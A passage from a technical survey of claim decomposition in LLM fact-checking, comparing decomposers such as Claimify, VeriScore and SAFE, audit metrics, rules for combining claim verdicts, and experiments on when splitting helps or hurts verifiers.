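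Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting claims that their source sentences don't support before verifying the rest. This raised the average FActScore from 33.0% to 35.6% with the Russellian prompt and from 24.1% to 27.6% with PredPatt. The filter takes little extra work and is clearly worth using, though it can't restore claims the decomposer left out.

They also found that the worked examples in a prompt matter more than the instruction. Sihao Chen and colleagues wrote a prompt with the instruction to split "as much as possible". In these tests it used the same examples as FActScore's prompt, and the two prompts had nearly the same DecompScore, 32.1 for Chen's and 31.7 for FActScore's. A developer who wants smaller claims should therefore rewrite the examples.

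### Why the count favours small claims

DecompScore is roughly the number of claims multiplied by the share of them that the source sentence supports. That share is between 94% and 98% for every prompted method, so the number of claims determines the ranking. WiCE's prompt has the highest share of supported claims but the lowest DecompScore. Wanner and colleagues intended the score to favor more, smaller claims because these show more exactly where an error is. They also examine individual splits closely, which is necessary because the count is not enough on its own.

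The count can mislead, as the invented sentence calling Babbage a "French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" shows. The sensible split has four claims and scores 4. A decomposer that instead writes three versions of "Babbage was a mathematician" and three of "Babbage was a philosopher" scores 6, although it leaves out both of the sentence's errors. Every claim it passes to the verifier is true, so the sentence gets a FActScore of 100%.

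Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, makes the same objection about repeated paraphrase and replaces the count with three measures:

- Completeness is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the claims taken together cover the original text.
- Correctness is the share of claims that the original text entails.
- Semantic entropy measures variety. The program puts two claims in the same cluster if either entails the other, and then computes $-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$, where $P(C)$ is the share of claims in cluster $C$.

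With natural logarithms, the four-claim split of the Babbage sentence has an entropy of $\log 4\approx1.39$, because each claim is its own cluster. The six paraphrases form two clusters and have an entropy of $\log 2\approx0.69$. They should also do badly on completeness, since none of them mentions France or food.

None of the three measures is much use alone. A decomposer that returns the original sentence is complete and correct but has an entropy of zero, while one that writes unrelated nonsense can have a very high entropy. In Huang's tests, the small model Llama 3.2 3B had the highest entropy, 2.62, but only 10.8% of its claims were correct.

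The entailment model behind the measures is another weak point. Huang trained it on artificial examples, which Qwen3-32B generated by splitting summaries of 180 Wikipedia articles. It was right on 99.1% of similar held-out examples but only 72.0% of MultiNLI, a standard entailment test. Three of the four ready-made models scored above 92% on that test. Huang's model may have learned to recognize Qwen's style of splitting better than entailment in general.

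*FactLens* (2025) provides a hand-curated benchmark and automatic evaluators of claim quality whose scores align with human judgments. It highlights the difficulty of preserving context and of making the claims, taken together, equivalent to the original text.

Some researchers doubt that an audit should check how small the claims are. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) omits this criterion because splitting has no clear stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" clearly contains two claims, one per state, but a decomposer could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and then "California exists".

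### How Claimify handles ambiguous sentences

Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research built Claimify, a decomposer that is more likely than most to skip a sentence. It takes a question and a model's answer, and processes the answer in four stages.

1. Splitting. A standard tool divides the answer into sentences. Claimify attaches nearby text to each one as context, usually the five sentences before it.
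2. Selection. A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the parts that aren't. A sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star at "mind blowing speeds", as fast as 600 turns a second, loses "mind blowing" and keeps the number. A sentence that only says a therapy "could revolutionize transplantation" goes no further.
3. Disambiguation. The model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. If the question and context settle the matter, it rewrites the sentence. Otherwise Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops it.
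4. Decomposition. The model splits what remains into standalone claims and puts anything it inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The selection and disambiguation stages each run three times, and a sentence has to pass at least twice to continue.

A sentence is ambiguous if a group of readers probably wouldn't agree on one reading. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If it's clear from the context that Company A builds solar panels and Company B saves water on farms, readers would choose the second meaning. If the only context is that both are "environmental pioneers", readers couldn't choose, so Claimify extracts nothing.

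When a sentence is ambiguous, most decomposers would pick one reading. If they picked the wrong one, the verifier would test a claim that the draft never made. Claimify avoids that mistake, but it discards the whole sentence even when part of it is clear. For example, it dropped "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018." Taniguchi could have made the announcement or designed the project. The date is the same either way, so a verifier could have checked it.

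When a decomposer drops a sentence, a program that corrects drafts leaves that sentence unchecked. The label at least lets the program show the sentence to a person or ask the model to rewrite it.

### Tests of entailment, coverage and context

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other decomposers, SAFE, DnD and VeriScore, on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for extraction in all four. SAFE adds instructions to FActScore's prompt and restores context in a second step. DnD splits sentences and restores context in one prompt. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses a single prompt, with instructions to extract only verifiable claims.

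To measure coverage, GPT-4o first broke each sentence into "elements" and labeled each one verifiable or not. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the two numbers are verifiable and "iconic" isn't, so a good set of claims includes the numbers and leaves out "iconic".

| Result | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 12,533 | 7,475 | 24,185 | 29,036 |
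| Claims that the answer entails | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 89.1% |
| Verifiable elements that the claims cover | 87.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Unverifiable elements that the claims don't state outright | 88.8% | 96.9% | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Good results in the context test, using Google | 80.6% | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

Claims that failed the entailment test typically contained outside knowledge or a faulty inference. One claim correctly described the Curiosity rover as NASA's, but the answer had only called it "the Curiosity rover". Another placed the Eiffel Tower's critics at the 1889 World's Fair, which may be false. The passage mentioned both the critics and the fair but didn't say the critics were there.

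SAFE and DnD cover a lot because they extract claims from almost every sentence. Neither has instructions for sentences that contain no facts, and both found claims in more than 96% of sentences, whereas human annotators saw a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences used for the coverage test. Their long lists of claims therefore include advice, opinion and speculation, which a verifier will try to judge true or false.

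The context test checks whether a missing detail would change the verdict. For example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, reads well by itself. But a search might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and a verifier would then reject a claim that was true of the podcast. Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-4o write the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence for the original and full versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 11.9% to 13.0% of the other decomposers' claims. Other claims also counted as bad results because the evidence for the original claim didn't support the full one, even though the verdicts agreed.

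Claimify's lead in this test is small, and its difference from VeriScore was no longer statistically significant when Bing was the search engine. About one claim in eight got a different verdict when its full context was included, and this rate, which barely varied between decomposers, is probably more important than Claimify's lead.

Automatic judges can be wrong, so the two researchers reviewed samples by hand. They disagreed with 5 of 80 entailment labels and 25 of 806 coverage labels. In 24 of those 25, GPT-4o had labeled an element as covered when it wasn't. For example, one answer included the statement that music can release brain chemicals such as dopamine. The extracted claims were that music can release brain chemicals and that dopamine is a brain chemical. GPT-4o labeled the original as covered, but the two claims together don't establish that music releases dopamine. An automatic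 coverage audit can therefore miss cases where extraction drops the connection between two facts.

The coverage figures also leave out sentences that Claimify dropped as ambiguous. This seems to favour Claimify, but it can't have made much difference, because those sentences were at most about 1% of the total. All exclusions together came to 9%, and fragments and other invalid sentences made up 8%.

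### What a verifiability filter leaves out

VeriScore's rule is a reasonable response to decomposers that try to fact-check advice. In the Copilot test, 98.6% of the elements it covered were verifiable, as intended, but it missed 44% of the verifiable elements. It returned nothing for about a third of the sentences in which annotators saw a factual claim.

A partial list of claims may be enough to estimate what share of a model's claims are true, as long as the missing claims are about as accurate as the rest. Omissions matter more when correcting a draft, because errors in the missing claims go unchecked. If errors were spread evenly over the verifiable content of these answers, 44% of the errors would never reach the verifier with VeriScore, compared with 12% with Claimify.

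Some of the gap may come from different definitions of "verifiable." Metropolitansky and Larson wrote the guidelines for what counts as verifiable, and one of the two researchers settled the annotators' disagreements. Under these guidelines, a sentence that is mostly opinion can count as factual if it contains a fact. For example, "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership" counts because it mentions John's job. A stricter reader might call the sentence praise and skip it.

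### Errors that change a verdict

Most of these audits score every departure from the draft alike, whether or not it affects anything later. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, started from the other end. They collected cases in which a verifier reached the right verdict on a whole text and the wrong one after a decomposer had split it, and then read the claims to see what had gone wrong. They sorted the errors into four groups:

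- Lost context: the claims omit a key detail, or a relationship such as cause or contrast. Splitting "The race started late because the track flooded" into a late start and a flood is an error of this kind.
- Ambiguity: a claim contains an unexplained "they", a vague phrase such as "the invention", or part of a name.
- Over-splitting: the claims repeat one another, or explain a simple fact in so many pieces that the meaning becomes harder to follow.
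- Altered meaning: a claim adds, invents or contradicts something.

GPT-4o then labeled the errors in a larger set of splits from FActScore's and VeriScore's prompts. FActScore's prompt, which asks for independent facts, produced far more over-splitting, while VeriScore's more often lost context. Over-splitting was common in both short and long texts. Splitting an input that was already a single concise claim also tended to make it ambiguous or change its meaning, particularly with FActScore's prompt.

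In one example, the FActScore and VeriScore prompts are both used to split a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. FActScore's prompt produces ambiguous claims, and VeriScore's omits a sentence that begins "Ultimately, the success of the Su-57". Hu and colleagues count the omission as missing key information. But a sentence with that opening could well be a forecast or a judgment, in which case VeriScore's rule would call for leaving it out.

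These findings seem to clash with the hand audits, in which nearly every claim was fine, but much of the difference comes from what the auditors were looking for. Bouchard and colleagues checked whether claims were faithful, standalone and complete, so a list that made the same point three times would have passed. Hu and colleagues treat that repetition as an error, though it would raise a DecompScore. Hu and colleagues also chose their cases because the verdict was wrong, so their reading shows which errors do damage but not how common those errors are in ordinary use.

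To test whether the categories were useful, Hu and colleagues adapted the error-detection prompt to revise splits. The model looks for the four kinds of error in a split, explains what it found, and uses the explanation to rewrite the split. GPT-4o-mini then judges the revised claims against search results. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after revision, where guessing would score 50%.

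| Test set | FActScore's splits | VeriScore's splits |
|---|---|---|
| FELM, 184 ChatGPT answers | 57.9% → 67.0% | 67.3% → 68.3% |
| BingChat, 396 Copilot answers | 49.9% → 56.7% | 54.2% → 55.2% |
| ClaimDecomp, 400 political claims | 58.1% → 58.6% | 59.4% → 59.9% |

Revision improves the results in all six comparisons, but by more than a point in only two, and a one-point difference on a few hundred texts could easily be due to chance. Both large gains are for FActScore's splits of long answers, which had the most over-splitting to undo. On FELM, revision brought FActScore's splits almost level with VeriScore's. Part of that gain may come from using a stronger model, because GPT-4o detected the errors, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini had written the original splits.

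Revision mostly made up for the drop in score that splitting had caused. On FELM, the same verifier scored 65.3% when it judged each answer whole. With FActScore's splits, it scored more than seven points below that before revision and less than two points above it afterward.

### Good claims and wrong verdicts

A verdict also depends on the evidence, the verifier and the rule that combines the results, and auditing the claims does not test any of these. Huang's experiments show that accurate claims can still lead to worse verdicts. Huang used the three measures as rewards to train a small decomposer, and 98.96% of its claims were correct, compared with 94.77% for Qwen3-32B, a model about forty times its size. The test was easy, as the reference splits averaged only 1.5 claims per text. When Huang gave the decomposer's claims to seven existing fact-checkers, all seven did worse than on the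 unsplit text, by 0.1 to 6.6 points of balanced accuracy.

Huang blames the combining rule, which accepted a text only if the checker accepted every claim in it. Splitting a text into more claims gives the checker more chances to reject a true one, including minor details that are hard to verify. *MiniCheck* (2024) used the same rule with a different decomposer and found that splitting gave no consistent gain and cost two to four times as much.

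Unlike most audits, *VetScore* measured how much its decomposer's mistakes changed the final scores, by rewriting the faulty splits by hand and rerunning the rest of the pipeline. The scores of the affected segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments. The mistakes hardly affected the overall average, but the test compares the pipeline only with itself, so it can't detect the verifier's errors on well-formed claims, which occur in both runs.

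## Experiments comparing split and whole-text checking

A verifier that judges nearly every claim correctly can still misjudge most drafts. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its errors are independent. The chance that it rejects nothing in a draft of 35 claims, all true, is then $0.95^{35}\approx0.17$. *MiniCheck* reports that the biographies used to test FActScore contain 26 to 41 atomic facts each, so 35 is a realistic number. To pass nine in ten wholly true drafts of that length, the verifier could reject only 0.3% of true claims.

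Suppose the same verifier catches 60% of false claims, and one of the 35 claims is false. The draft receives at least one rejection with probability $1-0.4\times0.95^{34}\approx0.93$. A wholly true draft receives one 83% of the time, so a rejection is only weak evidence that a draft contains a false claim. The verifier's balanced accuracy is 77.5% on single claims and about 55% on whole drafts.

The harm from rejecting true claims depends on what the program does next. If it rewrites only the rejected claims, fewer than two true claims per draft are at risk, but if it throws out every draft with a rejected claim, it loses five of every six good drafts.

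In practice, a verifier's errors tend to cluster. A verifier that can't find the right page about a person may reject everything the draft says about that person's career, so more of the other drafts will have no wrong rejections than the calculation suggests. Searching several documents makes a verifier more likely to accept false claims. *MiniCheck* accepts a claim if any one document supports it, so a verifier that accepts a false claim on 2% of documents would accept it almost 10% of the time when given five.

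### Rules for combining verdicts

Many verifiers return a score between 0 and 1 for each claim, and the pipeline has to combine these scores into one verdict. The simplest rules take the minimum or the ordinary average. The harmonic mean, $n/\sum_i(1/s_i)$ for $n$ claims with scores $s_i$, falls between the minimum and the average because low scores pull it down more than high scores pull it up. Low scores have a weaker effect on the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. Here is what each rule gives for a text with one claim scored 0.1 and all the others scored 0.9.

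| Rule | Three other claims | Ten other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.83 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both texts fail under the minimum and pass under the geometric and arithmetic means. Under the harmonic mean, the short text fails and the long one passes, although both contain the same doubtful claim.

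Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, chose the harmonic mean over the minimum, which was too sensitive to mistakes by the verifier or the decomposer. The choice matters less when scores are close to 0 or 1, as most fact-checkers' scores are, according to *MiniCheck*. For example, a claim scored 0.01 makes a text fail unless at least 111 others score 0.9. In practice, the harmonic mean therefore often works much like requiring every claim to pass.

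Some systems explicitly use that strict rule. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) marks an answer as contradicted if any of its claims is contradicted. If none is contradicted but at least one lacks evidence, it marks the answer as lacking evidence. True claims therefore can't outweigh a false one. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores a sentence by either the average score of its facts or the worst one.

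Multiplying the scores is stricter still. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence in each claim and tries both the product and the minimum of these scores as the confidence of the whole answer. Ten claims at 80% multiply to 11%, which is reasonable for a wrong answer even though 80% was too high for the individual claims. Training with the product therefore does little to teach the model to identify the weak claim. With the minimum, the whole answer gets 11% only if the model gives one claim that score.

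Flagging a whole text for any one bad claim finds more errors but raises more false alarms. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, built HallDetect, which checks a text against its source document. It scores each claim by taking the highest entailment probability across the source's passages and subtracting the highest contradiction probability. It combines the claim scores with a geometric mean, but flags the whole text if any claim scores zero or less.

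On summaries of news articles, the same entailment model applied to whole texts flagged 52% of the hallucinated summaries, and 83% of its flags were right. HallDetect flagged 96% to 100% of them, depending on which model split the summary, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were right. Splitting the summary may not account for all of the difference, because HallDetect also cuts the article into passages of five different sizes, up to 31 in all, and each passage is another chance to find a spurious contradiction. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

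*CREDENCE* (2026) instead gives a text whichever label most of its claims receive, so a stray rejection does no harm. Splitting raised accuracy on all five of its benchmarks, from 0.2 points on FEVER, where the claims are already atomic, to 25.8 points on SciFact, which has complex scientific claims. These are some of the best results for splitting, but a majority vote is a poor way to find a single error. It would accept "Charles Babbage was an English mathematician and food critic" because two of the three claims are true.

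### A formula for when splitting pays

Hu and colleagues, whose error categories appear among the audits above, also tried to explain why some researchers find that splitting helps and others find that it hurts. They define $A(k)$ as the verifier's accuracy on an input of complexity $k$, and approximate complexity by length or number of claims. Accuracy should fall as $k$ rises. If the original text has complexity $k_o$ and its claims have average complexity $k_d$, the ideal gain from splitting is $A(k_d)-A(k_o)$.

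Checking also goes wrong when the search returns irrelevant or misleading evidence. Let $e_r$ be the chance of this in one search. Without splitting, there is one search and the accuracy is

$$A_{\text{baseline}}=A(k_o)\,(1-e_r)$$

With splitting, every claim needs its own search. The combined retrieval error $E_r$ grows with the number of claims, and the decomposer adds an error $E_d$ of its own:

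$$A_{\text{decomposed}}=A(k_d)\,(1-E_d)\,(1-E_r)$$

Splitting is worthwhile when the second quantity is larger than the first. Suppose a verifier is 70% accurate on whole texts and 85% accurate on claims, while $e_r$ and $E_d$ are both 5%. The baseline is $0.70\times0.95=66.5\%$. With two claims and independent searches, splitting gives $0.85\times0.95\times0.95^2\approx73\%$. With four claims it gives about 66%, which wipes out the 15-point advantage. Splitting helps a stronger verifier less. If the verifier is 85% accurate on whole texts and 90% on claims, splitting into even two claims lowers the result from 81% to 77%.

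The formula is useful for thinking about the trade-off, but nobody can use it to predict a result yet, because Hu and colleagues didn't measure $E_r$ or $E_d$. It also counts every retrieval error as a wrong verdict, although a failed search on a false claim usually gives the right verdict, "unsupported". It multiplies by the verifier's accuracy only once, however many claims the verifier judges, so it leaves out the compounding in the 35-claim example.

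### Results on Wikipedia claims and ChatGPT answers

To test the idea, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini split texts with three prompts, retrieved evidence for each claim, and combined the verifier's scores for the claims by harmonic mean, with a threshold of 0.5. For comparison, the same verifier judged the unsplit text. The three verifiers were AlignScore, MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini. The first two are small models built for fact-checking, and AlignScore is the weaker of them. The table gives balanced accuracy. WiCE's texts are single claims, while FELM's are whole answers.

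| Splitting prompt | WiCE, AlignScore | WiCE, MiniCheck | FELM, AlignScore | FELM, MiniCheck | FELM, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 56.8% | 65.3% |
| VeriScore's | 52.2% | 74.7% | 56.1% | 59.0% | 67.3% |
| WiCE's | 56.3% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 58.8% | 64.4% |
| FActScore's | 56.9% | 71.1% | 54.5% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

On WiCE, MiniCheck did worse with every splitting prompt, and its score fell nine points with FActScore's prompt, which produces the most claims. AlignScore gained about two points from the same claims. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting mostly helps weak verifiers and tends to hurt strong ones. They cite an earlier finding from the FELM paper that splitting answers into claims helped ChatGPT as a verifier and hurt GPT-4.

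The averages hide a large shift in how often the verifiers accept a text. The next table uses FActScore's splits and shows each half of the balanced accuracy separately, with rejection rates calculated from the published figures. FActScore's prompt splits the long Copilot answers in BingChat into an average of 58 claims each.

| Test and verifier | Supported texts accepted, whole → split | Unsupported texts rejected, whole → split |
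|---|---|---|
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 73% → 53% | 87% → 89% |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 79% → 47% | 52% → 68% |
| BingChat, GPT-4o-mini | 84% → 17% | 26% → 82% |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 38% → 81% | 75% → 32% |
| BingChat, MiniCheck | 23% → 87% | 81% → 14% |

In the first three rows, more claims bring more rejections, and good texts fail along with bad ones, as expected from compounding. MiniCheck's results on long answers go in the opposite direction, probably because it looks for one document that supports everything it is given. Few web pages support an entire answer, but many support a short claim from it, so splitting changes MiniCheck from rejecting nearly everything to accepting nearly everything. Splitting doesn't make the verifier much better at telling good answers from bad ones in either case.

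This shift can also make splitting look better than it is. On FELM, splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall in accepting supported answers) from 48 to about 68. But a verifier that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 70, because about 54% of the FELM answers are supported.

There is better evidence that splitting can help small verifiers. Kamoi and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a verifier gives a supported text a higher score than an unsupported one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so accepting more texts doesn't by itself raise it. Splitting raised the AUROC of T5-Large, a language model fine-tuned on entailment data, from 79.2 to 83.3 on WiCE and from 80.2 to 87.2 on the 500 longest claims in VitaminC, another fact-checking test. The larger T5-3B gained three points on WiCE and two on VitaminC, and lost less than one on a set of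 long paraphrases.

Evidence was probably easier to find in those experiments, because each WiCE claim came with the web articles that Wikipedia cites for it, whereas Hu and colleagues searched for evidence themselves. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a clear gain from splitting only where each claim had its own matching evidence.

### Making the inputs longer or shorter

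If splitting helps because texts are complex, it should help more when a text is lengthened and less when it is shortened. Hu and colleagues tried both changes with MiniCheck as the verifier. They lengthened each claim in WiCE by putting the preceding sentences of the Wikipedia section in front of it. They shortened the answer segments in FELM by having GPT-4o divide each one into two claims, which took their labels from the original annotations.

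| Test set | Unsplit | Change with VeriScore's prompt | With WiCE's | With FActScore's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 80.0% | −5.3 | −3.2 | −8.9 |
| WiCE, lengthened | 55.5% | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| FELM | 56.8% | +2.1 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| FELM, shortened | 62.9% | −1.3 | −1.0 | −3.1 |

All six changes are in the predicted direction. The WiCE half is weak evidence, though, because lengthening the texts brought MiniCheck's performance close to chance, so it could not fall much further. The lengthened texts also kept their old labels. If the evidence didn't support an added sentence, a "supported" label was no longer correct, and a verifier that correctly rejected the text would be marked wrong.

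A third experiment controlled the number of claims. Hu and colleagues made 3,000 texts, each from one to nine single-sentence claims taken from BingChat answers, and told GPT-4o to split each text into an exact number of claims, from two to nine. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell as the number of claims rose. For longer texts, it rose and then fell. The best number of claims was never higher than the number of sentences, and Hu and colleagues suggest using the number of sentences as a limit. A limit of one claim per sentence is much coarser than the splits in the FActScore study, which averaged more than four facts per sentence for ChatGPT's biographies.

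### A verifier that learns to check several facts at once

A verifier can also learn to check every part of a sentence without a separate splitting step. MiniCheck learned to do this from artificial examples. GPT-3.5 split a sentence into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that implied it only when taken together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving one of them out gave a second document that supported most of the original sentence but not all of it. To label both documents correctly, the model had to detect one unsupported fact among several supported ones.

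The same developers used nine sets of human-labeled texts to test whether splitting still helped. They counted a sentence as supported only if all of its facts passed.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy, unsplit | Change with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | +0.3 |
| MiniCheck, largest version | 74.7% | −1.4 |
| MiniCheck, two smaller versions | 72.7% and 72.6% | +0.5 and +0.1 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | +1.1 |
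| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | +1.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | −1.9 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | −3.3 |

The averages also include a tenth set, whose texts were already atomic facts and so were not split. The weakest verifiers in this table lost the most, which counts against a simple rule that splitting helps weak verifiers. For GPT-4, splitting raised the cost of running the test from \$107 to \$212 and the score by 0.3 points. *MiniCheck* recommends not splitting until it clearly improves accuracy, except in search, where a query using a short claim may return evidence that a query using the whole sentence misses.

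These sentences had only two to four facts each, and the task was to label each sentence, not to repair it. An editor who needs to know which fact is wrong still has a reason to split the sentence, even if both methods are equally accurate.

### What a list of the draft's claims can't show

All of these tests ask whether what a text states is true. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, also tested whether a judge notices what an answer leaves out. Each judge was a language model that received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. It had to label the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported, and an answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partially supported. There were four designs, each using a single call to the model:

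- Candidate-side: list the claims in the candidate and check each against the reference.
- Holistic: apply a rubric that mentions correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing claims.
- Reference-side: list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Bidirectional: do both kinds of listing.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and made two candidate answers per question. One was an exact copy of the reference answer. For TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, usually a common misconception. ASQA's ambiguous questions have several correct answers, and QAMPARI's answers are lists. For these two datasets, the other candidate contained only the first half of the correct answers. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among three judges, Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

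| Design | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-side | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% |
| Holistic | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% |
| Reference-side | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% |
| Bidirectional | 96.8–98.0% | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% |

Splitting the candidate worked well for misconceptions, which contradict the reference. On ASQA it did worse than the rubric with every judge and used more tokens. GPT-4.1 with candidate splitting was right on 56.5% of ASQA answers, while calling every answer "supported" would have been right on half. It labeled only 16% of the half-answers partial. When it split the reference instead, it labeled 87% of them partial and used about 28% more tokens than the rubric. Splitting both used more tokens than splitting the reference alone and was less accurate on ASQA.

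The reason is built into the method. If $D$ is the set of claims in a draft and $R$ the set in a complete reference, candidate-side checking estimates

$$\frac{|D\cap R|}{|D|}$$

while completeness is

$$\frac{|D\cap R|}{|R|}$$

Deleting half the claims from a draft whose claims are all in the reference leaves the fraction of draft claims that the reference supports at 1, but halves the fraction of reference claims that the draft covers. A better verifier can't change this, because it only checks claims that are in the draft. A holistic judge at least considers completeness when reading the reference, and a reference-side judge checks the draft against a list of everything it should contain.

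The original candidate-side prompt didn't mention completeness, which could have made the comparison unfair, so Zhang also tried a version that asked for it. On 50 ASQA candidates, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with candidate-side splitting, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the rubric.

The rubric's advantage depends on whether incomplete answers count as "supported". Zhang relabeled 60 of the candidates and disagreed with nine of the original labels, all for incomplete ASQA answers that seemed correct enough to count as supported. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. Under these looser labels, candidate-side splitting beat the rubric with all three judges, 54 to 52, 54 to 53 and 55 to 53, and reference-side splitting came last. Differences of one or two answers are too small to rank the designs, and one person supplied all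 the labels. But changing nine labels was enough to reverse the order, so a developer needs to decide whether incomplete answers count as errors before choosing what to split.

A model checking its own draft usually has no reference text to split into claims. Chain-of-Verification can check where each politician on its list was born and remove those born outside New York, but these checks won't find a politician born in New York who is missing from the list. Finding missing names takes a question based on the user's request, such as "Which other politicians were born in New York?"

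### Judging the whole as often as the parts

Splitting a text into four claims gives the verifier four chances to find an error, so part of any improvement could come from the extra attempts. Few experiments control for this. The clearest one that does is in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027), which studied SQL database queries that a language model had written to answer plain-English questions. A query can run and return believable numbers while answering a slightly different question, so someone has to read it to check whether it does what the user asked.

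The DecoVal system divides a query into smaller queries called blocks and writes a short description of what each block should compute. The validator, a person or a model, compares each block with its description, and the query passes only if all of its blocks do. A program confirms that the blocks can be recombined into a query equivalent to the original, including any errors in it. No decomposer for ordinary prose can guarantee this equivalence.

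In the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol judged 305 queries, of which 243 were wrong and 62 were right. In the control condition, it judged each whole query as many times as DecoVal had blocks, about four on average. A query counted as rejected if the model rejected it at least once.

| Method | Wrong queries rejected | Right queries rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole query, judged once | 61 (25.1%) | 6 | 56.9% |
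| Whole query, judged once per block | 83 (34.2%) | 6 | 61.4% |
| DecoVal's blocks | 97 (39.9%) | 8 | 62.7% |

DecoVal caught 36 more errors than a single reading of the whole query. Reading the whole query repeatedly caught 22 more than a single reading, so most of the improvement came from repetition. Splitting raised balanced accuracy only about one point above what repetition achieved. When an experiment compares four claim checks with one whole-text check, as most of those above do, an improvement that seems to come from splitting could easily come from the extra attempts.

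Judging each query four times still produced only six false rejections, though independent errors should have produced many more. The model seems to have objected to the same few correct queries each time. Judging different blocks did increase false rejections. When the researchers cut the queries into 7.9 blocks on average, the three models they tested rejected 27 to 35 percentage points more of the wrong queries than when judging whole queries, but accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the right ones. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, balanced accuracy varied by less than three points across all block sizes. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at about four blocks.

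People gained more from checking in blocks than the models did. Twenty students who knew SQL each checked one query whole and another in blocks. Excluding one query per task that had too few readers, they caught 4 of 11 wrong queries when reading them whole and 10 of 11 when reading blocks, and never rejected a correct one. In nine of the ten rejections with blocks, they also identified the faulty block or one that used its result. The sample is small. Nobody asked the students to read a whole query four times, so some of their gain may also come from spending longer. On wrong queries, they took about 15 minutes with blocks and 8 without.

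Whole-query reading still found 13 errors that DecoVal missed. In one, an early step kept rows that had no match in another table, and a later grouping step turned each of them into an extra row in the result. The two steps were in separate blocks, and both looked correct. GPT-5.6 Sol detected the error only when it read them together. Rejecting a query if either method rejected it caught 110 errors, compared with 97 for DecoVal alone, and added at most two false rejections.

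## Experiments matching claim size to the verifier and the evidence

The best size for a claim depends on the model that will check it and on the evidence available. A small model trained on single facts may misjudge a sentence that contains four, while a model trained on whole sentences may do worse on fragments. If one article covers a footballer's whole career, a verifier can check a long sentence against it in one step. But if the date of a match is in one article and the venue in another, two short claims are easier to check. Smaller claims also require more searches and create more chances of a false rejection. A prompt with fixed worked examples can't adjust claim size to these conditions, so several groups have trained decomposers to suit a particular verifier.

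### Atomicity

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure the size of a claim by its atomicity:

$$\text{atomicity}=\log_2(\text{number of pieces of information})$$

A piece of information is a single nontrivial fact. "Babbage was French" has one piece, so its atomicity is $\log_2 1=0$. "Babbage was a French mathematician" has two, so its atomicity is 1. The full Babbage sentence has four, so its atomicity is 2. Confusingly, a higher atomicity means a less atomic claim, but the scale is convenient for splitting because cutting a claim into equal halves lowers its atomicity by one. Lu and colleagues also use −1 for claims that are partly trivial, such as "String exists", taken from a sentence about a poetry collection.

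To test different sizes, they took the atomic facts that annotators had written for FActScore's ChatGPT and PerplexityAI biographies. They merged the facts in pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on up to sixteen facts. A merged claim counts as true only if every fact in it is true. They gave these claims to three small verifiers and measured each verifier's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False":

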